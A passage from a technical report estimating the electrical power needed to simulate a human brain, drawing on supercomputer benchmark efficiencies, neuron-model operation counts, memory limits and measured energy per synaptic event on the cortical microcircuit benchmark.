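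Power also grows almost in proportion to performance in a second family of machines. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, uses the same AMD chips, cabinets and network as rzAdams, a much smaller machine there. El Capitan has 74 times the performance of rzAdams and is 3% less efficient (60.9 gigaflops per watt against 62.8), so the exponent relating power to performance is again 1.007. The smallest machine in this family, at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, is also the least efficient, at 52.3 gigaflops per watt.

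The network's layout helps explain why efficiency falls so little as the machine grows. *Jupiter State Of Matters* (von St. Vieth, 2025) lists 867 switches and 51,000 links in JUPITER's network, which works out at one switch for every 27 chips. The chips sit in 27 groups, each with its own full network, and more links join the groups. A message to the far side of the machine therefore passes through only a few more switches than a message to a neighbour. HPL also sends few messages for the amount of arithmetic it does, so the weaknesses of a poorer network would not show in its results.

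### What the listed power leaves out

TOP500's rules for measuring power define three levels of quality, and all six machines in the table qualified at Level 1, labelled "adequate" in the rules. *Status of L1/L2/L3 Submissions* (Bates, Feng and colleagues, 2021) explains how the levels differ. At Level 1, a site must meter only a tenth of the machine, or 15 nodes or 2 kilowatts' worth if either is larger. It must account for computing and network equipment, though it may estimate some of the power they use, and it reports average power during the core phase of the run. At Level 3, it must meter the whole machine and every participating subsystem for the whole run. Of the roughly 180 machines with measured power on the June 2021 list, only 14 reached Level 3. The Swiss national centre said Level 3 was no harder than the other levels and wanted it to be the only one, but Fujitsu's Numazu plant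 found it too difficult.

The Level 1 rule somewhat weakens the comparison between KAIROS and JUPITER. Fifteen nodes are nearly all of KAIROS, whose 64 chips fill 16 nodes. For JUPITER, the site is allowed to meter a tenth of the machine and scale up the result. Scaling up this way assumes that power is proportional to size, so the true exponent could be a little higher.

Measured shares for the missing equipment are old. In 2014 the EE HPC Working Group (2014), which develops the measurement rules, published figures for SuperMUC, a supercomputer near Munich:

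| Equipment counted | Gigaflops per watt | Power relative to computing alone |
|---|---|---|
| Computing only | 1.055 | 1.00 |
| Computing and network | 0.994 | 1.06 |
| Also storage, cooling and power distribution | 0.887 | 1.19 |

The group added that other sites were increasingly reporting that networks used 10 to 20% of total power. If JUPITER's storage, cooling and power distribution took the same share of power as SuperMUC's, they would raise its figure from 15.8 megawatts to 17.7. Newer machines may need less power for cooling, so 10 to 20% seems a fair allowance for everything a Level 1 figure omits.

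A listing may also cover only part of a computer. The Green500 entry for KAIROS lists 46 kilowatts, but it covers only the partition with graphics chips, and the machine also has ordinary processors. CALMIP's *KAIROS* (2025), a presentation by the centre that runs the machine, gives its power under HPL as 186 kilowatts, four times the listed figure.

The listed figures describe a machine at full load, so they leave out the energy it uses while idle. Suppose a supercomputer works 80% of the time and draws 30% of its full power while it waits for the next job. Including the idle energy then raises the average energy per job 7.5% above the full-load figure. The 30% is an assumption, but even if the idle draw were 60% of full power, the increase would be only 15%.

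### Why watts per core misleads

Only the five fastest machines on the November 2026 list reach one exaflop (10^18 operations per second, or 1,000 petaflops) on HPL. China's LineShine leads. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026) reports that none of the top ten had changed since June.

| Machine | Cores (millions) | HPL (petaflops) | Power (MW) | Watts per core | Gigaflops per watt |
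|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 13.79 | 2,198 | 42.22 | 3.06 | 52.1 |
| El Capitan | 11.34 | 1,809 | 29.69 | 2.62 | 60.9 |
| Frontier | 9.07 | 1,353 | 24.61 | 2.71 | 55.0 |
| Aurora | 9.26 | 1,012 | 38.70 | 4.18 | 26.2 |
| JUPITER Booster | 4.80 | 1,000 | 15.79 | 3.29 | 63.3 |

All five draw between 2.6 and 4.2 watts per core, but these figures cannot simply be multiplied by the number of cores a brain simulation would need, because "core" means different things on different rows. LineShine has only general-purpose processors, with 304 cores each. In machines with graphics chips, the count adds the processors' cores to the graphics chips' streaming multiprocessors, which are blocks that each contain many arithmetic units (The Next Platform, 2025). A GH200 chip therefore counts as 204 cores, with 72 in its general-purpose half and 132 in its graphics half.

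JUPITER draws more power per core than LineShine but does 22% more arithmetic per watt, because its average core does 31% more work. A single machine's power per core also changes with its settings. KAIROS draws 3.5 watts per core at full speed and 2.6 in its slower run. These figures include power used by memory and network equipment. Watts per core can safely be used only to predict the power of a larger machine with the same design and settings.

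### Dense arithmetic and irregular memory access

Gigaflops per watt is a better measure, but it depends heavily on the program. HPL gives an unusually high figure because it uses each number so many times. In its HPL run, JUPITER solved 22.5 million equations with as many unknowns. The equations are dense, meaning almost every unknown appears in every equation, so the machine had to hold about 5 × 10^14 coefficients. Solving N such equations takes about two-thirds of N³ operations, here 7.6 × 10^21, or about 15 million operations for each coefficient. As in matrix multiplication, this reuse keeps most of the memory traffic inside the chips.

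The High-Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark (HPCG) solves sparse equations, in which each unknown depends on only a few others. It starts from a guess and improves it in repeated passes. In a typical step, the processor uses each coefficient for one multiplication and one addition, then must fetch another from main memory. Several times per pass, all the processors must also combine their results into a total before any can continue. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the Top500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* describes HPCG as a test that rewards memory- and communication-bound workloads, which are closer to real scientific programs.

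LineShine, the fastest machine on both benchmarks, manages 2,198 petaflops on HPL and 22 on HPCG, a hundredfold loss. The results in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) are similar for other leading machines:

| Machine | HPL (petaflops) | HPCG (petaflops) | HPL divided by HPCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2,198 | 22.00 | 100 |
| El Capitan | 1,809 | 17.41 | 104 |
| Fugaku | 442 | 16.00 | 28 |
| Frontier | 1,353 | 14.05 | 96 |
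| Aurora | 1,012 | 5.61 | 180 |

JUPITER has no HPCG result, but TOP500's *ROMEO-2025* lists 0.13 petaflops for its smaller relative, 1/76 of that machine's HPL speed. Japan's Fugaku loses the least speed because its processors have unusually fast memory relative to their arithmetic speed. It runs HPL at a quarter of El Capitan's speed but nearly matches it on HPCG.

Simulating a brain is much more like running HPCG than HPL, because the machine does so little arithmetic each time it fetches a synapse's strength. The processors also have to exchange spikes before they can continue. HPCG's unknowns form a regular grid in which each depends only on its neighbours, whereas neurons fire at irregular times and many send spikes to distant regions. This makes a brain harder to simulate, because the simulator has less chance to fetch data in advance or keep its messages local. However, it can store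 synapses in fewer bits than the 64-bit numbers that HPCG uses.

The choice of benchmark can therefore change a power estimate more than any improvement in hardware from one generation to the next. Suppose a simulation needs 10^18 operations per second and would run on El Capitan or an equally efficient machine. At El Capitan's HPL efficiency, the simulation needs 16 megawatts. At its HPCG speed, the simulation needs 1.7 gigawatts, if the machine draws as much power on that benchmark as on HPL. A third benchmark, HPL-MxP, does much of its arithmetic at lower precision, and TOP500 (2026) lists El Capitan at 16.7 exaflops on it. On the same assumption about power, the simulation would need 1.8 megawatts. The highest of these estimates is nearly a thousand times the lowest.

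The gigawatt figure is probably somewhat too high because it uses power measured during HPL, the only benchmark for which TOP500 publishes power. A processor switches fewer transistors while it waits for data, as it often does in HPCG. But HPCG keeps the memory and network busy, and transistors leak current even when they aren't switching. Even if El Capitan drew only half as much power on HPCG, each operation would still take about 50 times as much energy as an HPL operation.

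### Végh's performance wall

János Végh, a Hungarian computer scientist, argued that the problem is more fundamental than slow memory. In *The performance wall of parallelized sequential computing* (2019), he wrote that supercomputers had practically reached the highest performance possible with the way they work, and that brain simulation would reach that limit first.

Végh extends Amdahl's law, under which the serial fraction of a job caps its speedup. He counts as serial anything that makes processors wait, including work by the operating system and the travel time of signals, and works out how small this fraction could be. An HPL run on China's TaihuLight supercomputer lasted 13,298 seconds, or about 2 × 10^13 clock cycles. Starting and ending the parallel work takes at least two cycles, which on its own would limit the speedup to 10^13. If the operating system has to switch tasks to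 start and end the work, that takes about 20,000 cycles and lowers the limit to 10^9. A signal takes about a microsecond, or another thousand cycles, to cross a machine with 100-metre cables and return. A processor that contacts millions of cores one at a time uses millions of cycles, although grouping the cores into clusters reduces the number.

Végh concluded that the serial fraction would stay near 10^-7. He predicted that if engineers simply enlarged the ten fastest machines of 2018, their HPL performance would level off at around 0.35 exaflops and HPCG-type programs would stay below 0.01 exaflops.

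Both predictions have failed. LineShine's HPL result is six times the first limit, and four machines (LineShine, El Capitan, Fugaku and Frontier) have exceeded the second. Four of the five exascale machines also rely on graphics chips, which Végh doubted were worth using in machines with millions of cores.

His formula suggests where the argument went wrong. He infers the serial fraction s from the share E of its theoretical peak that a machine with k cores achieves:

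s = (1/E − 1) / (k − 1)

KAIROS reaches 89% of its peak with 13,056 cores, so s is 9.3 × 10^-6. JUPITER reaches 82% of its peak with 4.8 million cores, which requires an s 200 times smaller. With the same s as KAIROS, it would reach about 2%. Most of what the formula treats as serial work in KAIROS must therefore be something else, such as idle arithmetic units inside each chip, and this kind of loss does not grow as a machine gains chips. JUPITER also solved a larger set of equations, which required 6,600 times as many operations as the one KAIROS solved, so each chip had 18 times as much work to do.

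Végh's limit for brain simulation has a similar weakness. He put the highest possible speedup at about 1,000, a hundredth of the limit for HPCG, based on a single published experiment, which simulated a patch of cortex with about 77,000 neurons. With 1,000 cores, each core simulates only 77 neurons, so it is not surprising that adding more cores stopped helping. A whole brain has about a million times as many neurons and could use far more cores.

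Végh makes a stronger argument about communication, which limits how fast a simulation can run even when there is plenty of parallel work. He points out that simulators advance all their neurons on a common time grid and flood the network with bursts of messages at each step. Suppose a simulator exchanges spikes after every 0.1 milliseconds of biological time, and a signal takes one microsecond to cross the machine and return. At real-time speed, each step can last 100 microseconds, so the round trip takes up only 1% of the step. At 100 times real-time speed, each step can last only one microsecond, so the round trip would leave no time to compute. Adding chips can't shorten the round trip, and their cores continue to draw power while they wait for spikes.

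## Estimating power from the number of operations a brain performs

The most direct way to estimate the power of a brain simulation is to choose a level of biological detail, count the floating-point operations per second it requires, and divide by the computer's efficiency:

power in watts = FLOP/s ÷ (gigaflops per watt × 10^9)

Dividing the number of operations a brain performs per second by a computer's efficiency gives an estimate of the power needed to simulate it. The most efficient of the very large supercomputers deliver a measured 60 or so gigaflops per watt on the HPL benchmark. The number of operations is an assumption, and it accounts for nearly all the disagreement between power estimates.

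### The levels in the 2008 roadmap

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) sorts possible simulations into eleven levels of detail. For eight of these, it estimates the FLOP/s by multiplying three numbers: how many things the computer has to update, how many operations each update takes, and how many times each thing is updated per second of brain activity. The last column converts these estimates to watts, at 60 gigaflops per watt.

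| What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s | Memory (terabytes) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | 17 kW |
| Spikes of single neurons (spiking network) | 10^18 | 8,000 | 17 MW |
| Voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron (electrophysiology) | 10^22 | 10,000 | 167 GW |
| Also the concentrations of about 100 small molecules (metabolome) | 10^25 | 10^6 | 167 TW |
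| Also proteins and gene activity | 10^26 | 10^7 | 1,670 TW |
| Also the states of protein complexes | 10^27 | 10^8 | 16,700 TW |
| Also where in the cell the complexes are | 10^30 | 10^9 | 1.7 × 10^7 TW |
| Every molecule | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 1.7 × 10^20 TW |

The power in the last row is several hundred thousand times the output of the sun. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, molecular simulations of ion channels cover a few microseconds at most, and simulating even one neuron this way for a useful length of time seems unrealistic.

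The roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. In an informal poll there, the consensus was that an emulation would need to model the brain at the level of a spiking network, electrophysiology or the metabolome. The power required varies by a factor of ten million across these three levels. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models, while two others thought an early emulation might have to include protein complexes. John Fiala, who drew up the original list of levels, thought a spiking network was the coarsest level that could capture what is specific to one person's brain, but that modelling ion channels and chemical signalling probably required the metabolome or a finer level.

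The poll is weak evidence. The thirteen participants whom Sandberg and Bostrom thank include several philosophers and an economist, and none of them could test their opinions on an emulation. A later model from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that hosted the workshop, still started from the poll's consensus. It draws the required level at random, with a mean near detailed electrophysiology and a variance of one level. Moving one level up from electrophysiology multiplies the estimated power by 1,000, and moving one level down divides it by 10,000.

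The individual estimates are also rougher than they look. For the spiking network, the roadmap lists 10^15 connections, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates per second. Their product is 10^19 operations per second, ten times the printed result, which would raise the power to 167 megawatts. For electrophysiology, it lists 10^15 compartments, 10,000 updates per second and 1,000 operations. The printed total of 10^22 is right if the 1,000 operations are per update, but the table gives them per millisecond, which would make the total 10^21 and the power 17 gigawatts.

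Sandberg and Bostrom called their numbers "quite debatable" but did not think this mattered much, because they wanted to estimate when a brain could be simulated. They calculated that making the simulation ten times as complex would delay it by only about five years. Errors matter more when estimating power, because an error in the number of operations changes the estimate by the same factor.

Simulating a virtual body and surroundings would add little to the power needed. The roadmap puts a complete body at around 100 teraflops (10^14 FLOP/s) and a convincing environment at several hundred teraflops. Together they would use roughly 10 kilowatts.

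### Counting operations in a neuron model

The roadmap's figures for operations per update are round numbers. A more careful estimate starts from the equations of a neuron model and counts the arithmetic in them. Eugene Izhikevich did this in 2004 for a range of models, including his own, which tracks a voltage v and a recovery variable u that makes a neuron harder to excite after a spike. With an input current I and two constants a and b, the computer updates them once per millisecond:

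v ← v + 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

u ← u + a(bv − u)

This takes five multiplications and seven additions or subtractions. Comparing v with the threshold for a spike makes 13 operations per millisecond.

Izhikevich counted about 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond for the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. They have four variables instead of two, and several exponentials that each take about ten operations to evaluate. They also need shorter time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, which alone accounts for a factor of ten.

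The next table multiplies such counts by 86 billion neurons and leaves out synapses for now. It includes the leaky integrate-and-fire model, the simplest in common use, in which the voltage drifts back towards its resting value and resets after each spike.

| Neuron model | Operations per neuron per millisecond | FLOP/s for 86 billion neurons | Power at 60 gigaflops per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 5 | 4 × 10^14 | 7 kW |
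| Izhikevich | 13 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 19 kW |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 1 compartment | 1,200 | 1.0 × 10^17 | 1.7 MW |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 5 compartments | 6,000 | 5.2 × 10^17 | 8.6 MW |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 1,000 compartments | 1.2 million | 1.0 × 10^20 | 1.7 GW |

The brain, the hardware and the speed are the same in every row, yet the power varies by a factor of about 240,000.

Izhikevich's model may take more operations than his count suggests. In 2014 Michael Skocik and Lyle Long counted operations in the same way but also required time steps short enough to give accurate results. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the behaviour of Izhikevich's model can change with the length of the step, and that an accurate run can take hundreds or thousands of operations per millisecond. The Hodgkin-Huxley model takes about as many. Much of the 92-fold difference between the two models therefore comes from how accurately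 the equations are solved.

### Adding the synapses

Zanichelli and colleagues apply Skocik and Long's approach to whole brains. They count the operations for one neuron and one synapse, then multiply by the number of each. Their simpler scenario combines leaky integrate-and-fire neurons with synapses whose current rises and decays along a fixed curve. In the more complex one, each neuron has five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments, and synapses temporarily strengthen or weaken with use. Neither scenario includes lasting changes to synapses, so the simulated brain could not form new memories. Both also omit glial cells and neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond.

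They conclude that a mouse brain would need a fairly small cluster of graphics chips. A human brain would need a very large one, though within reach of AI clusters such as xAI's Colossus, which had 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the time. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, who led the project behind the 2025 report, gives numbers for the simplest neurons.

| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
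| Neurons | 70 million | 86 billion |
| FLOP/s | 5 × 10^15 to 10^16 | 10^19 |
| Memory (terabytes) | 1 to 2 | 1,000 to 3,000 |
| Graphics chips | 20 | 20,000 |
| Power at 60 gigaflops per watt | 83 to 167 kW | 167 MW |
| Power of the chips at 700 watts each | 14 kW | 14 MW |

The estimate of 10^19 FLOP/s for the human brain is more than 20,000 times what the neurons alone would need in the leaky integrate-and-fire model. Updating synapses accounts for the rest. A time-based simulation updates every synapse at every step, typically 10,000 times per simulated second, whether or not a spike has arrived. With 3 × 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, 10^19 FLOP/s amounts to one to three operations per synapse per step.

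Most of this work is avoidable. If a cortical neuron fires once a second or less, a synapse has no new spike to process in at least 9,999 of those 10,000 steps. An event-driven simulation updates a synapse only when a spike reaches it. If each update takes ten operations, 10^15 synapses that each receive one spike per second need 10^16 FLOP/s, a thousandth of Schons's figure. Most of the remaining computation is then for the neurons. Five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, which still have to be updated at fixed steps because their voltages change continuously, would bring the total to about 5 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 9 megawatts.

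Zanichelli and colleagues also find that event-driven synapses reduce the number of operations by several orders of magnitude, even in their more complex scenario. They caution that the reduction can be smaller in large, densely connected networks with high firing rates, where managing so many events adds overhead.

Different assumptions about how often synapses update may also explain a discrepancy between Schons's estimates. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, Schons says that a digital neuron and its synapses usually need 1 to 10 million operations per second. For 86 billion neurons, that is 9 × 10^16 to 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 12 to 120 times lower than the 10^19 in his essay.

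### Precision and the speed a simulation reaches

The table for mouse and human brains gives two different power estimates for the same human simulation. At 60 gigaflops per watt, the simulation needs 167 megawatts, but 20,000 chips at 700 watts each draw 14 megawatts. The main reason for the difference is numerical precision. HPL uses 64-bit numbers, while Zanichelli and colleagues assume 16-bit operations, which an H100 can perform at a peak of about 10^15 per second, or about 1,400 gigaflops per watt.

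The chip reaches this peak only in special units that multiply whole blocks of numbers, as AI programs do. A brain simulation would struggle to get near the peak because it updates neurons one at a time. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an H100 peaks at about 67 teraflops, or 96 gigaflops per watt, which isn't far from 60. At that rate, 10^19 FLOP/s would take about 150,000 chips and 100 megawatts.

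Sixteen bits can also be too few to track a neuron's voltage. Near −65 millivolts, neighbouring values in the usual 16-bit format are about 0.06 millivolts apart. If a neuron is one millivolt away from rest and drifts back with a time constant of 10 milliseconds, its voltage changes by only 0.01 millivolts in a 0.1-millisecond step. The computer rounds the new voltage back to the old one, and the simulated neuron never returns to rest. A programmer can avoid the problem by storing the voltage's distance from rest or by adding up small changes in 32 bits, but someone has to check that each part of the model still works correctly after rounding.

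A larger correction accounts for the speed a simulation reaches in practice. If it loses as much speed as leading machines do on HPCG, the power needed rises by a factor of up to about 100. Zanichelli and colleagues say their estimates leave out such losses. They cite a 2020 analysis in which Cremonesi and colleagues found that memory bandwidth and delays between chips were the main bottlenecks in every kind of neuron simulation examined, from point neurons to compartment models.

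### When memory sets the size of the machine

Operation counts also leave out how much memory the simulation needs. For the spiking network, Sandberg and Bostrom allow 8 bytes per connection, four to record which neuron it leads to and four for its current state. With 10^15 connections, that comes to 8 petabytes (8,000 terabytes), more than El Capitan's 5.4 petabytes of fast memory.

The roadmap's 10^18 FLOP/s would use just over half of El Capitan's HPL speed and draw about 16 megawatts. However, the simulation needs one and a half El Capitans to hold the connections, and these draw 44 megawatts at full load.

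Making the simulation event-driven widens the gap. Ten operations for each of 10^15 synaptic events per second, plus Izhikevich's 13 operations per millisecond for each neuron, make about 1.1 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At HPL efficiency, this arithmetic would draw only 185 kilowatts. But the connections still take up 8 petabytes, so the machine is as large as before, and its full-load power of 44 megawatts is 240 times the estimate from the operation count. In practice it would draw less, because its processors would be idle most of the time. A machine designed for this job would have far more memory per processor, but on existing supercomputers, memory would determine how many chips the simulation needs.

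Running the simulation more slowly doesn't reduce the memory it needs. At a real-time factor of 1,000, it needs a thousandth of the arithmetic per second but must still store every synapse, unless it regenerates the connections at each step, as Izhikevich did, which adds arithmetic.

The 8-petabyte estimate is also uncertain. With 3 × 10^14 synapses, the total falls to 2.4 petabytes, which would fit into El Capitan. However, a four-byte address can distinguish only 4.3 billion destinations, too few for 86 billion neurons unless the simulator uses some form of local addressing. Schons estimates 1 to 3 petabytes for a human brain, or roughly one 32-bit number per synapse. That leaves no room for addresses, which the 2025 report excludes by counting only the variables that change during the simulation.

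His chip counts also seem to be based on memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so 20 of them hold 1.6 terabytes and 20,000 hold 1.6 petabytes, both within his ranges. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, arithmetic alone would require only 5 to 10 chips for the mouse brain and 10,000 for the human brain.

Even when the simulation fits in memory, the chips must read that memory quickly enough. Each of El Capitan's chips has 128 gigabytes of fast memory and can read about 5.3 terabytes per second, so reading all of it takes 24 milliseconds. A time-based simulation that fills the memory and reads every synapse at each 0.1-millisecond step would therefore run at least 240 times slower than the brain, however fast the chips do arithmetic. Running in real time would require spreading the synapses over 240 times as many chips, which would raise the power from 44 megawatts to more than 10 gigawatts. An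 event-driven simulation reads each synapse only about once per simulated second, so bandwidth should be sufficient if the simulator can read long runs of synapses stored next to each other.

Memory has become scarcer relative to arithmetic. Zanichelli and colleagues compare El Capitan with NEC's Earth Simulator, which in 2004 had 10 terabytes of memory and a speed of 41 teraflops. El Capitan is about 42,400 times as fast but has only 540 times as much memory, or 0.003 bytes for each FLOP/s compared with the Earth Simulator's quarter of a byte. Chips that do more arithmetic per watt will therefore not proportionally reduce the power needed to simulate a brain unless their memory improves as well.

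### Matching the brain's abilities instead of copying it

The estimates so far are for simulations that copy the brain's mechanisms. Carlsmith's are for software that only has to match the brain's performance on tasks, so it can leave out any mechanism that doesn't affect that performance. He uses four methods.

His mechanistic method estimates the computation needed to simulate the brain's signals only as closely as he thinks the tasks require. He assumes 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second and 1 to 100 operations per event. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, which would require between 170 watts and 1.7 megawatts.

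The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, such as the retina, and scales up the computer's operation count to the whole brain. Eric Drexler made such comparisons in 2019, and AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* quotes his conclusion that systems running at around 10^15 FLOP/s exceed the brain's basic functional capacity. The method's weakness is that the rest of the brain may do something harder than the part that has been reproduced.

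The limit method uses physics to set an upper bound on how many operations a brain can perform. Erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, the Landauer limit, so a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every operation erases at least one bit, the brain cannot perform the equivalent of more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The roadmap's figures for electrophysiology and the metabolome, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP/s, are both above this bound. They estimate the arithmetic needed to simulate the brain's electricity and chemistry, which can be much greater than the amount of computation the brain itself performs.

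The communication method compares how much information moves within brains and computers. AI Impacts reports that eight supercomputers followed 1 to 2 billion links per second in a large network for every trillion FLOP/s of speed. If every synaptic event counts as following one link, a brain with 6 × 10^13 to 10^15 events per second matches a supercomputer of about 3 × 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP/s. This is higher than most of the mechanistic range because those supercomputers were much better at arithmetic than at moving data.

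Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. At 60 gigaflops per watt, computers running at these speeds would draw 17 kilowatts and 17 gigawatts. The probabilities are his own judgements after weighing the four methods, and they assume that someone has written the software, which he warns may be very hard.

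### How the assumed count fixes the answer

AI Impacts (2015) collected published estimates of the computing power needed to replicate the brain's relevant activities, which ranged from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. At 60 gigaflops per watt, the lowest estimate would require 17 watts, slightly less than the brain itself uses. At the same efficiency, the highest would require 170,000 terawatts, about as much as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

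Estimates can differ widely even at a similar level of detail. The 2008 roadmap and the more complex scenario in the 2025 report both simulate ion channels and voltages in separate compartments. The roadmap assumes 10^15 compartments, or about 10,000 per neuron, and arrives at 167 gigawatts. With five compartments per neuron and Izhikevich's operation count for the Hodgkin-Huxley equations, simulating the neurons takes 9 megawatts. The number of compartments accounts for a factor of about 2,300 in the difference, and the number of operations per compartment for another factor of eight. Zanichelli and colleagues cite Carlsmith as saying that two to five compartments are enough in many situations, but add that highly detailed models could need hundreds.

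An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s depends on the equations chosen to model its neurons, because neurons do not perform floating-point operations that could be measured. Researchers can test those equations by running the simulation and checking whether it behaves like the animal, but nobody has yet faithfully emulated even a worm with 302 neurons.

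## Estimating power from the measured energy of simulated synapses

An operation count divided by a supercomputer's efficiency leaves out much of the energy that a spiking network uses to move data. A second method starts from simulations that researchers have run on real hardware. They meter the energy a run uses and divide it by the number of synaptic events, so the result covers memory, communication and waiting as well as arithmetic. Multiplying it by the number of synaptic events in a brain each second gives the power needed to simulate the brain at its own speed:

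power in watts = joules per synaptic event × synaptic events per second

### What researchers measure

Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, define the energy per synaptic event as

energy used during the run ÷ (biological time simulated × synaptic events per biological second)

The researchers calculate the rate of synaptic events instead of counting each event. For each type of neuron in the network, they multiply the number of neurons by their average number of outgoing connections and by their firing rate, then add up the products. They exclude the energy used to build the network before the run.

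The result depends heavily on the network. Researchers had earlier measured 20 nanojoules per synaptic event on SpiNNaker, a neuromorphic machine made of small low-power cores. When a different team simulated a realistic piece of cortex on it in 2018, it measured 5.9 microjoules per event, about 300 times as much. Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019) give two reasons in *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware*. The 2018 team had spread the network thinly over six circuit boards, so the power that the boards draw regardless of activity was divided among fewer events. The simulation also ran 20 times slower than the brain, which kept the boards on for longer.

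A comparison between machines therefore needs a standard network. The usual choice is the cortical microcircuit benchmark, which Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface with 77,169 point neurons and about 300 million synapses, based on data from rats and cats. The neurons are leaky integrate-and-fire models arranged in four layers, and each layer has one population that excites other neurons and one that inhibits them. The connections are random, with a different probability for each pair of populations. *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* describes the benchmark as the smallest network with both a realistic number of synapses per neuron and a realistic chance, one in ten, that two neurons connect.

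In ten seconds of biological time, the benchmark's neurons fire about 2.47 million spikes. Each spike reaches 3,880 neurons on average, producing a total of 9.6 billion synaptic events. A machine that used 9,600 joules to simulate those ten seconds would use one microjoule per event.

### How researchers check accuracy

An inaccurate simulation can use less energy, so an energy measurement is useful only if the network behaves correctly. Two correct runs will not produce the same spikes, because the wiring and starting voltages are random, so researchers compare three distributions with those from a trusted simulator: how often each neuron fires, how irregular the gaps between its spikes are, and how strongly pairs of neurons fire together. Senk and colleagues recommend simulating 15 minutes of biological time for this comparison and discarding the first half second, before the activity has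 settled.

The check is much too weak for a brain emulation. Senk and colleagues note that the correlations stay the same even if every synapse of a given type has the same strength. A simulator can also pass if it regenerates the connections as it runs, as Izhikevich's and one of the fast systems of 2022 did. An emulation cannot take either shortcut, because much of what distinguishes one brain from another is in the strengths of particular synapses.

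### The record from 2018 to 2026

Senk and colleagues collected the benchmark results published up to 2023. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) added a faster result on Graphcore's AI processors in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*. The table's last column is calculated from the other figures and the benchmark's 960 million events per biological second.

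| Year | Hardware | Real-time factor | Microjoules per event | Average power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Cluster of 24 server processors | 2.47 | 9.94 | 3,900 |
| 2018 | SpiNNaker, 6 boards | 20 | 4.4 | 210 |
| 2018 | One graphics chip (Tesla V100) | 1.84 | 0.47 | 250 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1.00 | 0.60 | 580 |
| 2022 | Two server processors | 0.67 | 0.33 | 470 |
| 2023 | One graphics card (RTX 4090) | 0.27 | 0.074 | 260 |
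| 2023 | 35 programmable chips (neuroAIx) | 0.05 | 0.048 | 920 |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore processors | 0.044 | 0.013 | 290 |

(The 2018 SpiNNaker figure is lower than the 5.9 microjoules in Rhodes and colleagues because Senk and colleagues list a different measurement. The programmable chips are FPGAs, whose circuits a user can reconfigure for one task.)

The energy per event fell by a factor of about 750 from the 2018 cluster to the 2026 Graphcore system. This exaggerates the progress, because the cluster's operators had chosen the number of processors that gave the highest speed. With six processors, the same type of machine used 5.8 microjoules per event. In 2018, the V100 was already 20 times as efficient as the cluster. Rhodes and colleagues also cite a small graphics chip, the Jetson TX2, that used 0.3 microjoules per event while running 25 times slower than the brain. The Graphcore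 system is about 23 times as efficient as that chip.

Most of the gain came from finishing sooner while drawing similar power. The V100 and the RTX 4090 both drew around 250 watts, but the RTX 4090 ran the benchmark almost seven times as fast and used about a sixth of the energy.

### Where the gains came from

The simulators in the table divide biological time into steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so they repeat the same cycle 10,000 times per biological second. On the Graphcore system, each cycle takes 4.4 microseconds.

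Each core first updates its own neurons, advancing them by one step and recording which of them fire. This takes very little arithmetic. Lindqvist and Podobas (2024), in *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs*, ran the benchmark on a single FPGA, and most of their versions used less than 10% of the chip's arithmetic units. Computing the neurons' voltages with twice as many bits did not significantly change the speed.

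The cores then collect the spikes into lists. Only about 25 of the 77,169 neurons fire in an average step, so the lists are short.

Next the cores send the lists to one another. A spike can take as little as 0.1 milliseconds to reach its target, so no core can start the next step until it has received the spikes from the current one. Graphics chips have a further delay because they launch each part of a program separately. GeNN, the simulator behind the V100 and RTX 4090 results in the table, makes four launches per step, and each takes at least 2.5 microseconds. Senk and colleagues calculate that these launches alone limit GeNN to about ten times the brain's speed.

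The last phase, delivery, takes the most time. For every spike, the machine looks up the synapses the spike reaches and adds the strength of each to a buffer, which holds it until the target neuron is due to receive it. Each step has 25 spikes with 3,880 connections each, so it requires nearly 100,000 of these additions, scattered irregularly across memory.

The largest improvements came from delivering and exchanging spikes more efficiently. In the 2018 SpiNNaker run, each core updated its neurons and handled every spike sent to them, including more than 300 packets of background input in some steps. Rhodes and colleagues gave these jobs to separate cores and passed the background input through shared memory. These software changes made the simulation run 20 times as fast on the same type of chip, with about a seventh of the energy per event.

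Lindqvist and Podobas gained a factor of almost six in speed by moving the buffers from external memory into the FPGA itself. Schöfmann and colleagues moved the synapses onto the chip as well. Each Graphcore processor has 1,472 cores, each with 624 kilobytes of memory, and a core can read any part of its own memory in six clock cycles. At seven bytes per synapse, the benchmark just fits on four processors. The programmers also sorted the neurons into 16 groups and stored the synapses so that each core receives spikes from only one group and has to look up one or two spikes per step instead of 25.

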